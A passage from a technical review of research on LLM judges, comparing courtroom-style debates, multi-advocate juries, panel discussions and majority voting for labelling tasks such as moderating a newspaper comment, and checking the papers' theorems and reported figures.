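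In Courtroom-LLM the judge's prompt lists every label, so the judge can choose one outside the shortlist. But no advocate will have argued for that label, and the judge's task under the prompt is to decide which of two arguments is right. In the Emotion case that Jung and Jung print, even the precedents cover only the two shortlisted labels. Before running any debates, a user can measure s by counting how often the top two labels include the correct one on a labelled sample. Jung and Jung don't report this figure for ANLI or Emotion. If s is low, the user can lengthen the shortlist and give each label an advocate, or let the judge answer "neither" and send the item back.

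Jung and Jung acknowledge that their system has trouble with "neutral", the ANLI label for a claim that the text neither supports nor contradicts. They don't explain why, but the debate format probably contributes. An advocate for "entailment" or "contradiction" can point to a line in the text, while an advocate for "neutral" has to argue that no line proves or disproves the claim. If the shortlist contains only the other two labels, no advocate argues for "neutral".

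One of their ANLI cases concerns the tennis player Helena Sukova and the claim that she enjoyed going to professional football games. The text mentions only her tennis career, so the correct label is "neutral", but five plain runs of the model all returned "contradiction". In the courtroom, the advocate for "contradiction" wrote that the text could neither support nor refute the claim, which is the definition of neutral. The parallel judges chose "neutral" by three to two, and the sequential judges also reached that label. The debate corrected the error only because this advocate failed to defend its side, so a more skilful advocate might have preserved it.

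The precedents in the same case could also confuse a judge. The reason attached to the "neutral" precedent is that the text expresses no positive or negative sentiment. That definition of "neutral" applies to classifying opinions, not to comparing a claim with a text.

### Later courtroom classifiers

No exact replication of Courtroom-LLM has appeared, but Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, ran a similar test with fewer confounds. They used 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 250 each from law exams, Japanese bar exams, US tax cases, privacy policies and a civil-service logic test. A plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied, and a judge decided. GPT-5-mini played every role and also provided the single-answer baseline, which received the same two retrieved examples as the courtroom. Because there were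 only two possible answers, the test needed no shortlist that might omit the correct one.

Under these conditions the courtroom brought no significant gain. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false "yes" answers, stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline's. The methods that Steging and colleagues tested differed from the baseline on about 7.5% to 10% of questions. Where the courtroom differed, it was right 47% of the time, so it changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-5-mini is stronger than GPT-4o and had less room to improve. Steging and colleagues also did not select ambiguous questions, so they could have missed a benefit confined to hard cases.

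A good speech can direct the judge to words the judge can check, as the line about shed break-ins did in the funfair debate. One of the repaired answers is another example. The question was whether a privacy policy covers collecting WiFi location data. The baseline answered "no" because the clause never mentions WiFi. The plaintiff pointed out that the clause defines geolocation data as any information indicating a device's position and gives GPS only as an example, and the judge agreed.

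Wrong "no" answers also made up a smaller share of the courtroom's errors (66%) than of the baseline's (82%). Steging and colleagues suggest the more polarised format may be the cause. The plaintiff also gives two of the three speeches and has the last word, which could push a judge toward "yes".

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) tested a mock court of LLMs on 435 pairs of nearly identical functions, one with a security flaw and one without. A security researcher lists possible flaws, the code author rebuts or concedes each one, a moderator summarises, and a review board decides. With GPT-4o in every role, the court labelled both functions correctly in 18.6% of pairs, about twice the 9.2% for a single GPT-4o prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

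The trial mainly made GPT-4o more likely to flag functions, whether flawed or sound. The court wrongly flagged both functions in 41.2% of pairs, up from 9.9%. It caught about 60% of the flawed functions, up from 19%, but it also flagged 53% of the sound ones, up from 17%. Overall accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 53.6%, on a test where guessing gets 50%. A newspaper using the same method to moderate comments might remove many more harmless ones.

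A more elaborate debate doesn't guarantee an advantage over a single model either. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, had LLM advocates argue over 120 claims about COVID-19, searching medical abstracts for new evidence as they argued. The advocates then swapped sides and argued again before three different judge models voted. The system was right on 81.7% of claims, ten percentage points better than a simpler debate. But GPT-5-mini, one of the advocates, was right on 85.8% when it answered alone in a single call with retrieved evidence. The difference is only five claims, but the debate system used about 211,000 tokens per claim.

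Chowdhury and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Removing the searches during the debate caused the largest drop in accuracy, 7.5 points, although the judges agreed with one another more. Using one judge instead of three lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, or four claims. No variant removed only the advocates, so the value of their speeches is as uncertain here as in Courtroom-LLM. Accuracy also varied widely between three runs of the full system, which scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%.

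*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) records how the judge reaches its verdict. A prosecutor and a defender argue over whether a young offender will be arrested again within three years, and the judge privately notes its current prediction, reasons and confidence after the opening statements, after the rebuttals and at the end. This is a research exercise, and Chun and colleagues say nobody should use it for sentencing or parole. The notes show which exchange changed the prediction, which Courtroom-LLM's one-line verdicts don't. The confidence figures are less useful, because Chun and colleagues found no correlation with accuracy. A newspaper with such a log could trace a bad decision afterwards, but it couldn't use the judge's stated confidence to pick out doubtful verdicts in advance.

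## What do several parallel advocates for each answer add?

A label with only one advocate can lose because of one weak speech, as "anger" did in Courtroom-LLM. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024, revised March 2026) try either giving each side several advocates or letting a single advocate improve its case over several rounds. D3 decides which of two answers to a question is better, but the newspaper could use it on the funfair comment by replacing the answers with "hateful" and "not hateful".

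### How D3 reaches a verdict

In the MORE (Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation) protocol, three advocates for each answer write short defences in parallel. Another model call merges each side's three defences into one of under 150 words. A judge then scores each merged defence from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well it responds to the opponent's points, so each side's total is between 6 and 120.

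Extra advocates give each side more chances to find a good argument. One of three advocates for "not hateful" might notice the eleven break-ins even if the other two miss them. But another might invent the teenage suspects, and the merging prompt includes an instruction to give the strongest points but none to check them against the article. The three advocates are also copies of one model, so they may all make the same argument.

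SAMRE (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation) has one advocate per answer and up to five rounds. In every round, each advocate tries to improve its case using the judge's feedback and its opponent's previous argument.

In both protocols, a jury of five more copies of the model makes the final decision. Each juror receives a persona, such as a retired ethics professor, a social worker or a business owner. Jurors separately read the whole transcript, including the judge's scores, then score both answers and explain why. The majority wins, and the judge's cumulative score breaks ties. Five jurors can tie only if one of them scores the answers equally. The jurors aren't independent of the judge, because a mistaken score in the transcript could sway all five.

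The jurors' explanations are more informative than Courtroom-LLM's one-line verdicts. Harrasse and colleagues examined 500 explanations and found that 94% cited the debate. In 48 of 50 disagreements between jurors, the researchers could identify the point of dispute, such as whether accuracy mattered more than completeness. An editor could use the explanations to see why a jury split, although a juror may cite an argument that had no effect on its vote.

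### Agreement with people, and its cost

The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with human preferences between different models' answers. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played every role.

| Method | Agreement with human preferences | Cohen's kappa | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| MORE | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| SAMRE | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

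ChatEval, in which models discuss the answers, reached 78.2%. On two other benchmarks, MORE and SAMRE beat the single judge by 13.6 to 15.5 points.

These percentages measure how well a method predicts the choices of people who often disagree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports that pairs of people agreed on 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% human agreement on MT-Bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

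SAMRE scores 1.2 points higher than MORE but uses about 50% more tokens. The extra rounds may not cause the gain, since *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that opening speeches alone worked as well as debates with rebuttals. Both token counts also look too low. MORE needs fourteen model calls (six advocates, two mergers, a judge and five jurors), and each must read both answers. If a single judge uses 850 tokens to read the answers and reply, fourteen calls should use far more than the 3,050 published for MORE. That count may omit the jury or the repeated reading, so a newspaper should measure token use on its own comments.

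SAMRE's stopping rule limits token use by ending the debate when the gap between the two sides' scores stops changing, or the debate reaches a limit on rounds or tokens. Across 1,200 evaluations, 58% of debates stopped by round two, and the average length was 2.71 rounds. The rule used 40% fewer tokens than running all five rounds. When Harrasse and colleagues forced debates to continue past the stopping point, only 6% of verdicts changed, mainly in ties. They report 92% accuracy with the rule, which doesn't match the 86.3% in their main results.

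The rule makes sense for clear cases, where further argument is a waste. But a stable gap shows only that the judge has settled on a view. A judge that misreads "they" in the first round may settle just as quickly as one that reads it correctly.

### Does the score gap widen with more advocates?

Harrasse and colleagues also present a theorem in support of parallel advocates. Write g for the judge's score of a defence, and f₁ⱼ and f₂ⱼ for the defences that advocate j writes for answers 1 and 2. The theorem compares the best-scoring defence on each side with a single defence on each side:

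E|maxⱼ g(f₁ⱼ) − maxⱼ g(f₂ⱼ)| > E|g(f₁) − g(f₂)|

E is the average over many debates. The claim is that the average gap between the two sides' scores is larger when each side can use the best of several defences.

When scores have a maximum, adding advocates can shrink the expected gap between two sides, because it pushes both toward the top of the scale, where there is less room between them. Suppose each defence is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's score is that of its best defence. If F(x) is the probability that a side scores below x, the expected gap between two independent sides with the same F is 2∫F(1 − F)dx. With one advocate each, F(x) = x and the expected gap is 2(1/2 − 1/3) = 1/3. With three, a side scores below x only if all three defences do, so F(x) = x³ and the expected gap is 2(1/4 − 1/7) = 3/14. On the judge's scale of 6 to 120, the gap would shrink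 from 38 points to about 24.

In this example neither answer is better. One form of the theorem assumes that the better answer's scores "stochastically dominate" the other's, meaning they are more likely to exceed any given level, but the claim can still fail. Let the worse answer's scores be uniform, as before, and let the better answer's scores follow the distribution F(x) = x². The mean scores are 1/2 and 2/3. With three advocates each, the means rise to 3/4 and 6/7, so the difference falls from 1/6 to 3/28. The expected gap also falls, from 1/3 to about 0.19.

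The gap is also the wrong thing to maximise, because a judge can be wrong by a wide margin. In the last example, the better answer outscores the worse one in two thirds of debates when each answer has one advocate. With k advocates each, the probability is 2k/3k, which is still two thirds.

Extra advocates widen the gap when only the better answer has good arguments left to find. If every defence of the worse answer scores 0.5, while defences of the better answer range evenly from 0.5 to 1, the expected gap grows from 0.25 with one advocate to 0.375 with three. The proof in an earlier version of the paper similarly assumes that the side already ahead gains more from extra advocates. This is plausible when one answer contains a plain error, but much less so for a comment that divides informed people, since both labels then have good arguments to find.

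The theorem also doesn't describe what MORE does. The theorem assumes that each of the three defences is scored separately and the highest score is taken, whereas MORE merges the defences and scores the result once. The merged text could be better than the best single defence, or worse if merging dilutes a decisive point.

According to another theorem, the gap settles at its true value over repeated rounds. But the theorem assumes that the expected gap approaches that value, so it can't establish that debate leads a judge there. The gap may also grow because one prompt in the earlier version tells the judge to give feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds".

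### Advocates or jurors?

The revised paper includes an ablation, an experiment that varies the parts of a system to measure what each contributes. One juror without a persona agreed with human preferences on 72.5% of comparisons. Five jurors without personas reached 81.3%, a gain of 8.8 points, and giving them personas raised agreement another 3.8 points, to 85.1%. These two changes account for MORE's entire lead over the single judge.

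The lone juror's agreement and kappa are identical to those of the single judge in the main test. If that juror read the transcript, the advocates' arguments didn't improve a single reader's scores. If it didn't, going from one juror to five also added the transcript, so the 8.8-point difference could come from the transcript or the extra jurors. This ablation therefore can't isolate the contribution of debate, although Harrasse and colleagues say their ablations do.

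A gain of 8.8 points from voting alone would be surprisingly large. A majority vote of five fully independent jurors who are each right 72.5% of the time would be right 86.8% of the time, a gain of 14.3 points. These five jurors are copies of one model reading the same text, yet they would have achieved more than half of that gain. When Jung and Jung took a majority vote over runs of GPT-4o, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.6 to +5.6 points. Even the best panel that Laddha and colleagues tested gained almost nothing over a single judge.

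Personas may help by making the copies' mistakes more varied. Which personas are used hardly matters. Ten randomly chosen sets of five averaged 85.9%, compared with 86.1% for the hand-picked set and 82.7% for jurors without personas. Personas raised agreement from 75.2% to 80.9% on tasks such as writing, ethics and roleplay, but only from 80.1% to 80.6% on coding, maths and factual questions. Both final figures are below the 85.1% for MT-Bench as a whole, which is impossible if the two groups cover all the tasks.

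The jury also made verdicts less dependent on which answer came first. The lone juror gave the same verdict in both orders 81.7% of the time, and five jurors with personas did so 94.8% of the time. A panel without advocates can also reduce this dependence somewhat. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined the verdicts of three different models, including GPT-4o-mini. On easier comparisons, the panel's verdict changed with the order in 11.6% of pairs, compared with 13.3% for its most consistent member.

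The earlier version of D3 supports almost the opposite conclusion about the jury. GPT-4-Turbo alone agreed with MT-Bench's human preferences 85% of the time, compared with 88% for MORE, 90% for SAMRE and 92% for SAMRE without a jury. Each of the other five models tested also did one or two points better without the jury. By these figures, the debate produced the improvement and the jury slightly reduced it.

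Both sets of results are uncertain. The single judge's score differs by 12.5 points between the two versions, about as much as MORE's gain in the later version. The 92% score is also hard to reconcile with how often people disagree. If two people agree on 81% of comparisons, even a judge that always chose the more popular answer would match an individual's choice at most about 89% of the time. A higher score is possible if the researchers pooled several people's votes or used easier comparisons.

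A cleaner test has the same panel vote before and after it reads a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told some to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, so that panels would start near 50% accuracy. The majority of three judges was right 50.5% of the time before reading the debate and 53.8% after, which was not a significant gain. The majority of seven reached 56.3%, not significantly better than three. Planted beliefs may make a judge harder to persuade than a juror without them, so D3's transcripts could still help its jury. Human judges did improve, and their majority's accuracy rose from 43.1%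 to 62.5%.

D3 combines arguments with votes, as does Courtroom-LLM, whose parallel judges vote. To separate their effects, researchers could test one juror and five jurors, each with and without the transcript, keeping the personas and instructions the same. The difference between five jurors with the transcript and five without it would measure what the arguments add to a vote. This test is practical because five single judgments would use about 4,250 tokens, fewer than the published figure for SAMRE.

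Measuring what parallel advocates add requires another condition, in which the five jurors read a single round with one advocate per side and each advocate's speech is as long as MORE's merged defence. Comparing MORE with SAMRE doesn't isolate their effect, because SAMRE has fewer advocates but also more rounds.

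## What happens when the judges discuss a case and then vote?

Judges on a panel can share their reasons with each other without advocates or a separate judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model label an item independently. Each copy then reads the others' labels and reasoning and answers again. The discussion ends when all seven agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides.

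Two theoretical results conflict on whether discussion improves accuracy. Hu and colleagues prove that the vote is more accurate after a discussion than before it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that discussion does not change a judge's expected accuracy.

### Why one proof predicts a gain

Hu and colleagues assume that each item has one correct reading. For the funfair comment, this might be that "they" means the Traveller family. A judge starts with some belief in every possible reading and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it reads the panel's answers. For the correct reading C and a rival reading R, the updated odds are:

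B(C) / B(R) = [P₀(C) / P₀(R)] × [P(text | C) / P(text | R)] × Π [P(answer | C) / P(answer | R)]

P₀ is the judge's initial belief, and Π is the product of one ratio for each answer on the panel. The proof assumes that the text is more probable under C than under R, and that judges who adopt C are more likely to give the correct label. It also assumes that the answers are independent once the reading is fixed, and that at least one of the first answers is more probable under C than under any rival.

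That answer contributes a ratio above 1, which shifts belief toward C. Judges with a stronger belief in C give the correct label more often, so the next round contains better answers and accuracy keeps rising.

The argument has two gaps. First, one ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee that the whole product is above 1. Suppose one answer is twice as probable under C, while the other six are twice as probable under R. The product is 1/32, so belief in the correct reading falls. Second, Hu and colleagues show that a panel does better with a good answer than without one, but their conclusion requires accuracy to rise from each round to the next.

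The proof's other gap is that it treats the first vote as no more accurate than the average judge, apart from a small error term. But if seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time, so the error term is about 17 points. A discussion that raised each judge's accuracy to 80% but made them always agree would lower the panel's accuracy from 87.4% to 80%.

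Hu and colleagues acknowledge that judges who copy one another violate the independence assumption, and copying is hard to avoid once they have read each other's answers. They also accept that the link between the correct reading and the correct label may weaken on highly ambiguous tasks.

### Why the other proof predicts no change

In Choi and colleagues' model, each judge works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a judge's urn holds three balls for "hateful" and two for "not hateful", so it answers "hateful" with probability 3/5. After reading the answers of a five-judge panel, including its own, the judge adds one matching ball for each answer. A 4–1 vote for "hateful" raises that probability to 7/10, while a 4–1 vote for "not hateful" lowers it to 4/10.

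On average, these changes cancel out. Let A be the number of balls in the urn, p the share for the correct label and N the number of answers the judge reads. If the panel's average belief in the correct label is also p, the judge expects to read pN correct answers, and its expected new share is:

(pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single discussion may move a judge toward or away from the correct answer, but the judge's average accuracy over many discussions stays at p, however many rounds they last. This result assumes that the panel's average belief equals the judge's own, which is true when the judges are identical copies and all read one another.

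The theorem concerns individual judges, and discussion can make their majority vote less accurate even when it doesn't make them less accurate individually. If "hateful" is the correct label in the urn example, the first vote of five judges is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of discussion, each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right 66.7% of the time, because all five have added the same balls and now tend to be wrong together.

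In a mixed panel, the outcome depends on which judge is hardest to sway. Suppose one judge's urn holds 20 balls and that judge is right 90% of the time, while another's holds two and that judge is right half the time. After they read each other's answers, their average accuracy rises from 70% to about 74%, because the less accurate judge shifts much further. If the less accurate judge had more balls, discussion would lower the average.

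The two proofs reach different conclusions because they assume different things about whether a correct answer is more persuasive than a wrong one. In the urn, every answer adds one ball, regardless of its reasoning. Hu and colleagues' judges weigh an answer by how well it fits each reading, and the text supports the correct reading.

Choi and colleagues tested how much such an advantage would improve accuracy. In one version, a program with access to the answer key prevented judges from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, panels of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83% accuracy across seven tasks, compared with about 71% for an ordinary discussion. Nobody has an answer key for new comments, so the advantage would have to come from the arguments. That is more likely when the dispute is about who "they" refers to than when it is about what counts as "demeans".

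### Does discussion beat the first vote?

Hu and colleagues compared discussion with a majority vote by seven copies of the same model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the vote first, then the percentage after discussion.

| Collection | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 57.83 → 58.83 | 66.22 → 69.81 | 60.25 → 62.58 | 77.75 → 81.83 |
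| JudgeBench | 54.60 → 56.70 | 59.52 → 59.68 | 60.84 → 58.90 | 66.13 → 68.06 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.15 → 41.62 | 62.39 → 58.51 | 53.94 → 55.34 | 72.01 → 74.30 |
| BIG-Bench | 70.80 → 71.10 | 76.60 → 72.20 | 81.80 → 74.00 | 81.50 → 82.30 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.62 → 62.75 | 60.88 → 60.38 | not tested | 68.00 → 69.25 |
| JudgeAnything | 84.96 → 84.96 | 68.42 → 67.67 | not tested | 83.46 → 85.71 |

In LLMBar and JudgeBench, the judges decide which of two responses is better. In TruthfulQA they pick the true answer from three, and in the last two collections they compare answers about images. The BIG-Bench items are a small part of that benchmark, in which the judges decide whether statements about sport are plausible.

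Discussion wins in 15 of the 22 comparisons, loses in six and ties in one. The average gain is only 0.3 points, and most differences are smaller than the margins of error Hu and colleagues give. Gemini, the strongest model on five of the six collections, improves on all six, by about two points on average. Llama improves on LLMBar but loses 7.8 points on BIG-Bench.

Hu and colleagues attribute the poor results on BIG-Bench to judges already agreeing on simple tasks, which leaves little for discussion to improve. That would explain why discussion didn't help, but not why Llama lost 7.8 points. Some panels that had voted correctly must have switched to wrong answers during the discussion. On JudgeBench, the panels moved toward having either all seven judges right or all seven wrong within two rounds.

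The same team also tried an existing system in which debaters take opposite sides and a judge decides. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored below the plain vote on all five collections they tested. They suggest that equal time for both sides gives the wrong side too good a chance of persuading the judge.

They also propose ending a discussion early, once the number of correct judges per item follows a stable pattern. A newspaper couldn't apply this rule directly to new comments, because counting correct judges requires knowing the correct labels. It would lose little by fixing the number of rounds in advance, since Gemini scored at most 0.6 points lower when stopped after three rounds than with the adaptive rule.

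Choi and colleagues found that majority voting scored higher than discussion. They gave five copies of a model seven tasks, mostly exam-style questions, and tried three ways of arranging which copies read each other's responses. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9% with a majority vote and 73.8% with the best form of discussion. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 72.4% and 69.9%, respectively.

For Qwen, the vote's lead over discussion comes entirely from arithmetic. The vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic questions, while the form of discussion that did best overall was right on 76%. On the other six tasks, the two were almost equal, averaging 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for discussion. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

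Only one of the seven tasks, choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two responses, resembles judging. Neither small model did much better than chance on it, with or without discussion. GPT-4 was right on 56.1% of these pairs by majority vote and 54.6% to 55.8% after discussion. These figures are weak evidence of how a capable panel would handle a hateful comment.

The martingale prediction also fits only some of the data. On four of the tasks, the average Qwen judge's accuracy changed by about a point or less between rounds one and five. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, a single Qwen answer was right 81.4% of the time, but accuracy was already down to 54.0% in the first recorded round, so most of the loss may have happened in the first exchange.

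Some earlier successes for discussion may come from software that misread the answers. When Choi and colleagues told each judge to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on school maths problems and discussion scored 88.7%. When they used an earlier study's answer-extraction method, discussion appeared to win, with 75.3% to voting's 67.0%. A second round can give a model another chance to write its answer in a form the program can read, and the resulting higher score would look like better reasoning.

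Laddha and colleagues found that small models did badly when they discussed cases. Three judges saw a reference answer and independently decided whether a student's solution was correct. They then criticised and refined their verdicts for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Voting without discussion had added just 0.06 points, but all seven main discussion panels were less accurate than their own strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points.

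The largest loss was in a mixed panel, which scored 84.5%, compared with 87.8% for its strongest member, Qwen3-4B, alone. The other two judges were weaker, so a vote without discussion might also have lost accuracy. Panels of three copies of the same model are a fairer test because no member is a weaker model. Three copies of Phi-4-mini lost 0.69 points, and three of Qwen3-4B lost 0.77. But the copies ran at different temperatures, and Laddha and colleagues didn't report how the same copies voted before the discussion.

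A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss, as Laddha and colleagues point out, so a confident mistake can spread easily. The funfair comment gives them more to discuss, but it has no reference answer, so a confident mistake would be harder to catch.

Consistency can be a misleading measure of a panel's success, because judges that copy one another can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Feng and colleagues measure consistency by testing whether a judge's preference stays the same when the two answers swap places, and whether its preferences among six answers form a coherent ranking. By these measures, panels improved on single judges by up to 15%. Across thirteen single models, more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate on difficult LLMBar items, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but this relationship may not hold for panels whose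 judges discuss the case.

The discussion system ChatEval beat a single judge in Harrasse and colleagues' test, but this doesn't show that discussion helps, because the gain could have come just from having several judges.

### One round removes most of the disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how discussion affects judges' votes. Seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each of 600 computer programs solved its assigned problem. Shu could check every verdict by running the programs on a full set of tests.

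The judges first voted without seeing one another's answers. In each of three further rounds, they received the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each judge. Shu removed the judges' names and shuffled the order, so no judge could defer to a well-known model.

On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a usable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion, then to 98.6% and 99.3% in the next two rounds. The majority's accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.8% to 92.4%, because the discussion corrected only two wrong majorities and made no correct majority wrong.

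The number of errors changed little over the discussion, but the judges stopped disagreeing about them. The first vote was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of those. After the third round, the panel was wrong on 22 programs, and all seven judges agreed on every one. Using disagreement to find doubtful verdicts would therefore have flagged two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterwards.

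When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, they moved toward the majority of their peers 96.3% of the time, excluding ties. In one case, a judge found a real bug but dropped it, citing only the other reviewers' verdicts and nothing in the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." On the funfair comment, a judge that had noticed the missing teenagers might drop its objection in the same way.

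Some models changed their verdicts far more often than others. In the first round, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. In the urn model, this difference corresponds to judges starting with very different numbers of balls.

### Did the arguments persuade anyone?

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round of discussion with three controls. In one, the judges saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. In another, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications that could apply to any program. In the third, they saw nothing from their peers and were only asked to look carefully a second time. The table gives the results for the 280 programs with usable verdicts under every condition.

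| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, nothing from peers | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Nothing from peers, second look | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

About 80% of the rise in unanimity came from Shu asking the seven judges to think again separately. Kohli's judges also converged when they reasoned before voting, and their errors became more correlated. Extra thought may lead different models toward the same conclusion, right or wrong.

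Seeing the real verdicts raised unanimity by another six points, and adding the reasons raised it by another 4.3 points. The 4.3 points are an upper estimate of the effect of argument, because the reasons also made the prompt longer and changed its format. Shu showed only short extracts and limited each answer to 400 tokens, so fuller arguments might have had more effect.

Judges readily followed the majority even when the verdicts they saw were random. Seeing random verdicts led to slightly less unanimity than the second look, because it sometimes pulled judges away from a verdict they would otherwise have shared. But on a slightly larger set of programs, 89.5% of the changes went toward the verdict the random majority favoured. Judges changed about the same number of verdicts in every condition, so the peers mainly influenced the direction of the changes.

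This pattern is closer to Choi and colleagues' urn model than to a discussion in which correct answers have a clear advantage. The urn model doesn't explain the second look, though, because a judge that doesn't see its peers' answers would have no reason to move toward them.

### The hardest cases dropped out

Shu began with 600 programs but could follow only 291 to the end. If even one judge's response had no verdict that a script could extract, Shu dropped the program from that round onward. This happened more often with contested programs. Of the 277 programs lost in the first round of discussion, 31.1% had split the judges 4–3, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The first vote had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others.

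Unanimity was 25.0% among all 600 programs at the start and 93.8% among those that survived the first round. Comparing these figures would exaggerate the effect of discussion, because the survivors were easier from the beginning. Shu avoids this error by following the same programs throughout.

Tracking the same programs across rounds still leaves out the ones that were lost. Only ten of the 291 tracked programs began with a 4–3 split, so the experiment is weak evidence of how discussion affects the closest cases, which matter most here. Failures by one judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, were involved in 256 of the 277 losses. Unanimity rose just as sharply when Shu left that judge out, from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. Oddly, that analysis still covered only 298 programs, although leaving the judge out should have kept many more.

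All the programs also had a definite right answer. A smaller test on maths problems gave similar results, with unanimity rising from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven. Neither test included a vague policy or a comment that informed people disagree about. On such material, a unanimous vote would hide real disagreement as well as any mistakes.

### Keep the first votes

The newspaper should save every judge's label and reasons before any judge sees another's answer. Given Shu's second-look control, it should also save them before asking any judge to reconsider. It can still hold a discussion afterwards if it stores the later votes separately and doesn't count agreement among them as new evidence.

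Another check is most likely to help when the first vote is close. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the rest. The 98 close splits made up 16% of the programs but contained 34 of the 107 errors, about a third. Checking only those splits would miss the other 73 errors, and most of the verdicts checked would already be right.

Timing also matters when the extra evidence counts as one vote. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the tests on the program. One vote can reverse a seven-judge majority only when the split is 4–3, so the test results had few chances to help. Before discussion, the test results reversed the majority in eight of 2,037 substitutions, involving two programs, and every reversal was correct. After discussion, they reversed none. An outside judge with the power to overrule the panel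 could still change a unanimous verdict, but could no longer use the votes to tell which verdicts to doubt.

Jung and Jung's sequential judges and Harrasse and colleagues' jurors see other judges' labels or scores before they vote. So a newspaper using either system would need to hold a separate vote, based only on the comment, article and policy, before any advocate writes.

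## Does a judge that reads the transcript beat the vote it replaces?

Once the newspaper has saved the first votes, it can compare them with the verdict of a judge that reads the arguments. In the tests so far, a judge that read whole transcripts rarely beat the vote on split cases and sometimes did worse. Methods that overrode the majority more selectively did better.

### What the judge has to beat

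When a deadlock is between two labels and one of them is correct, a coin toss is right half the time. A judge that is right on 60% of such deadlocks therefore gets 10 more right per 100 than a coin toss would.

On a 2–1 split, the judge improves on the vote only if it is right more often than the majority. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right on 70% of 2–1 splits. If a judge that is right on 60% of these splits decides them instead, the number of correct labels falls from 70 to 60 in every 100.

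Only the judge's overrides change the result. Let m be the majority's accuracy on split cases, s the share of wrong majorities that the judge corrects, and f the share of correct majorities that it replaces with a wrong label. The change in accuracy on splits is:

(1 − m)s − mf

The judge beats the vote when s/f is greater than m/(1 − m). The judge in the example corrects 60% of wrong majorities and spoils 40% of correct ones, so its ratio is 1.5. If a coin flip would otherwise settle a deadlock, m is 0.5 and any ratio above 1 is enough. The more accurate the panel is on its split cases, the higher the ratio has to be. It must exceed 2.33 when m is 0.7 and 9 when m is 0.9.

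*Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can check claims made in peer reviews. Two models labelled each claim, and a person settled their disagreements. On the disputed claims, GPT-5-mini was right about 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 41%, and neither about 10%. Choosing between the two labels at random would therefore be right about 45% of the time. A judge should have to beat both that and the 49% from always trusting GPT-5-mini.

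Some current systems send every disagreement to an adjudicator. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 assess each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra decides whenever they differ on any label. When two of the three agree, GPT-6 Astra improves on a majority vote only if it is right more often than that pair.

### GPT-4o against a 2–1 majority

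*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could beat such a majority. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six collections, covering science, maths, common sense, popular misconceptions and the meaning of pronouns. Each model answered alone, then twice read the others' responses and answered again. After the last round, the panel split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect judge of the splits would have raised this to 84.3%.

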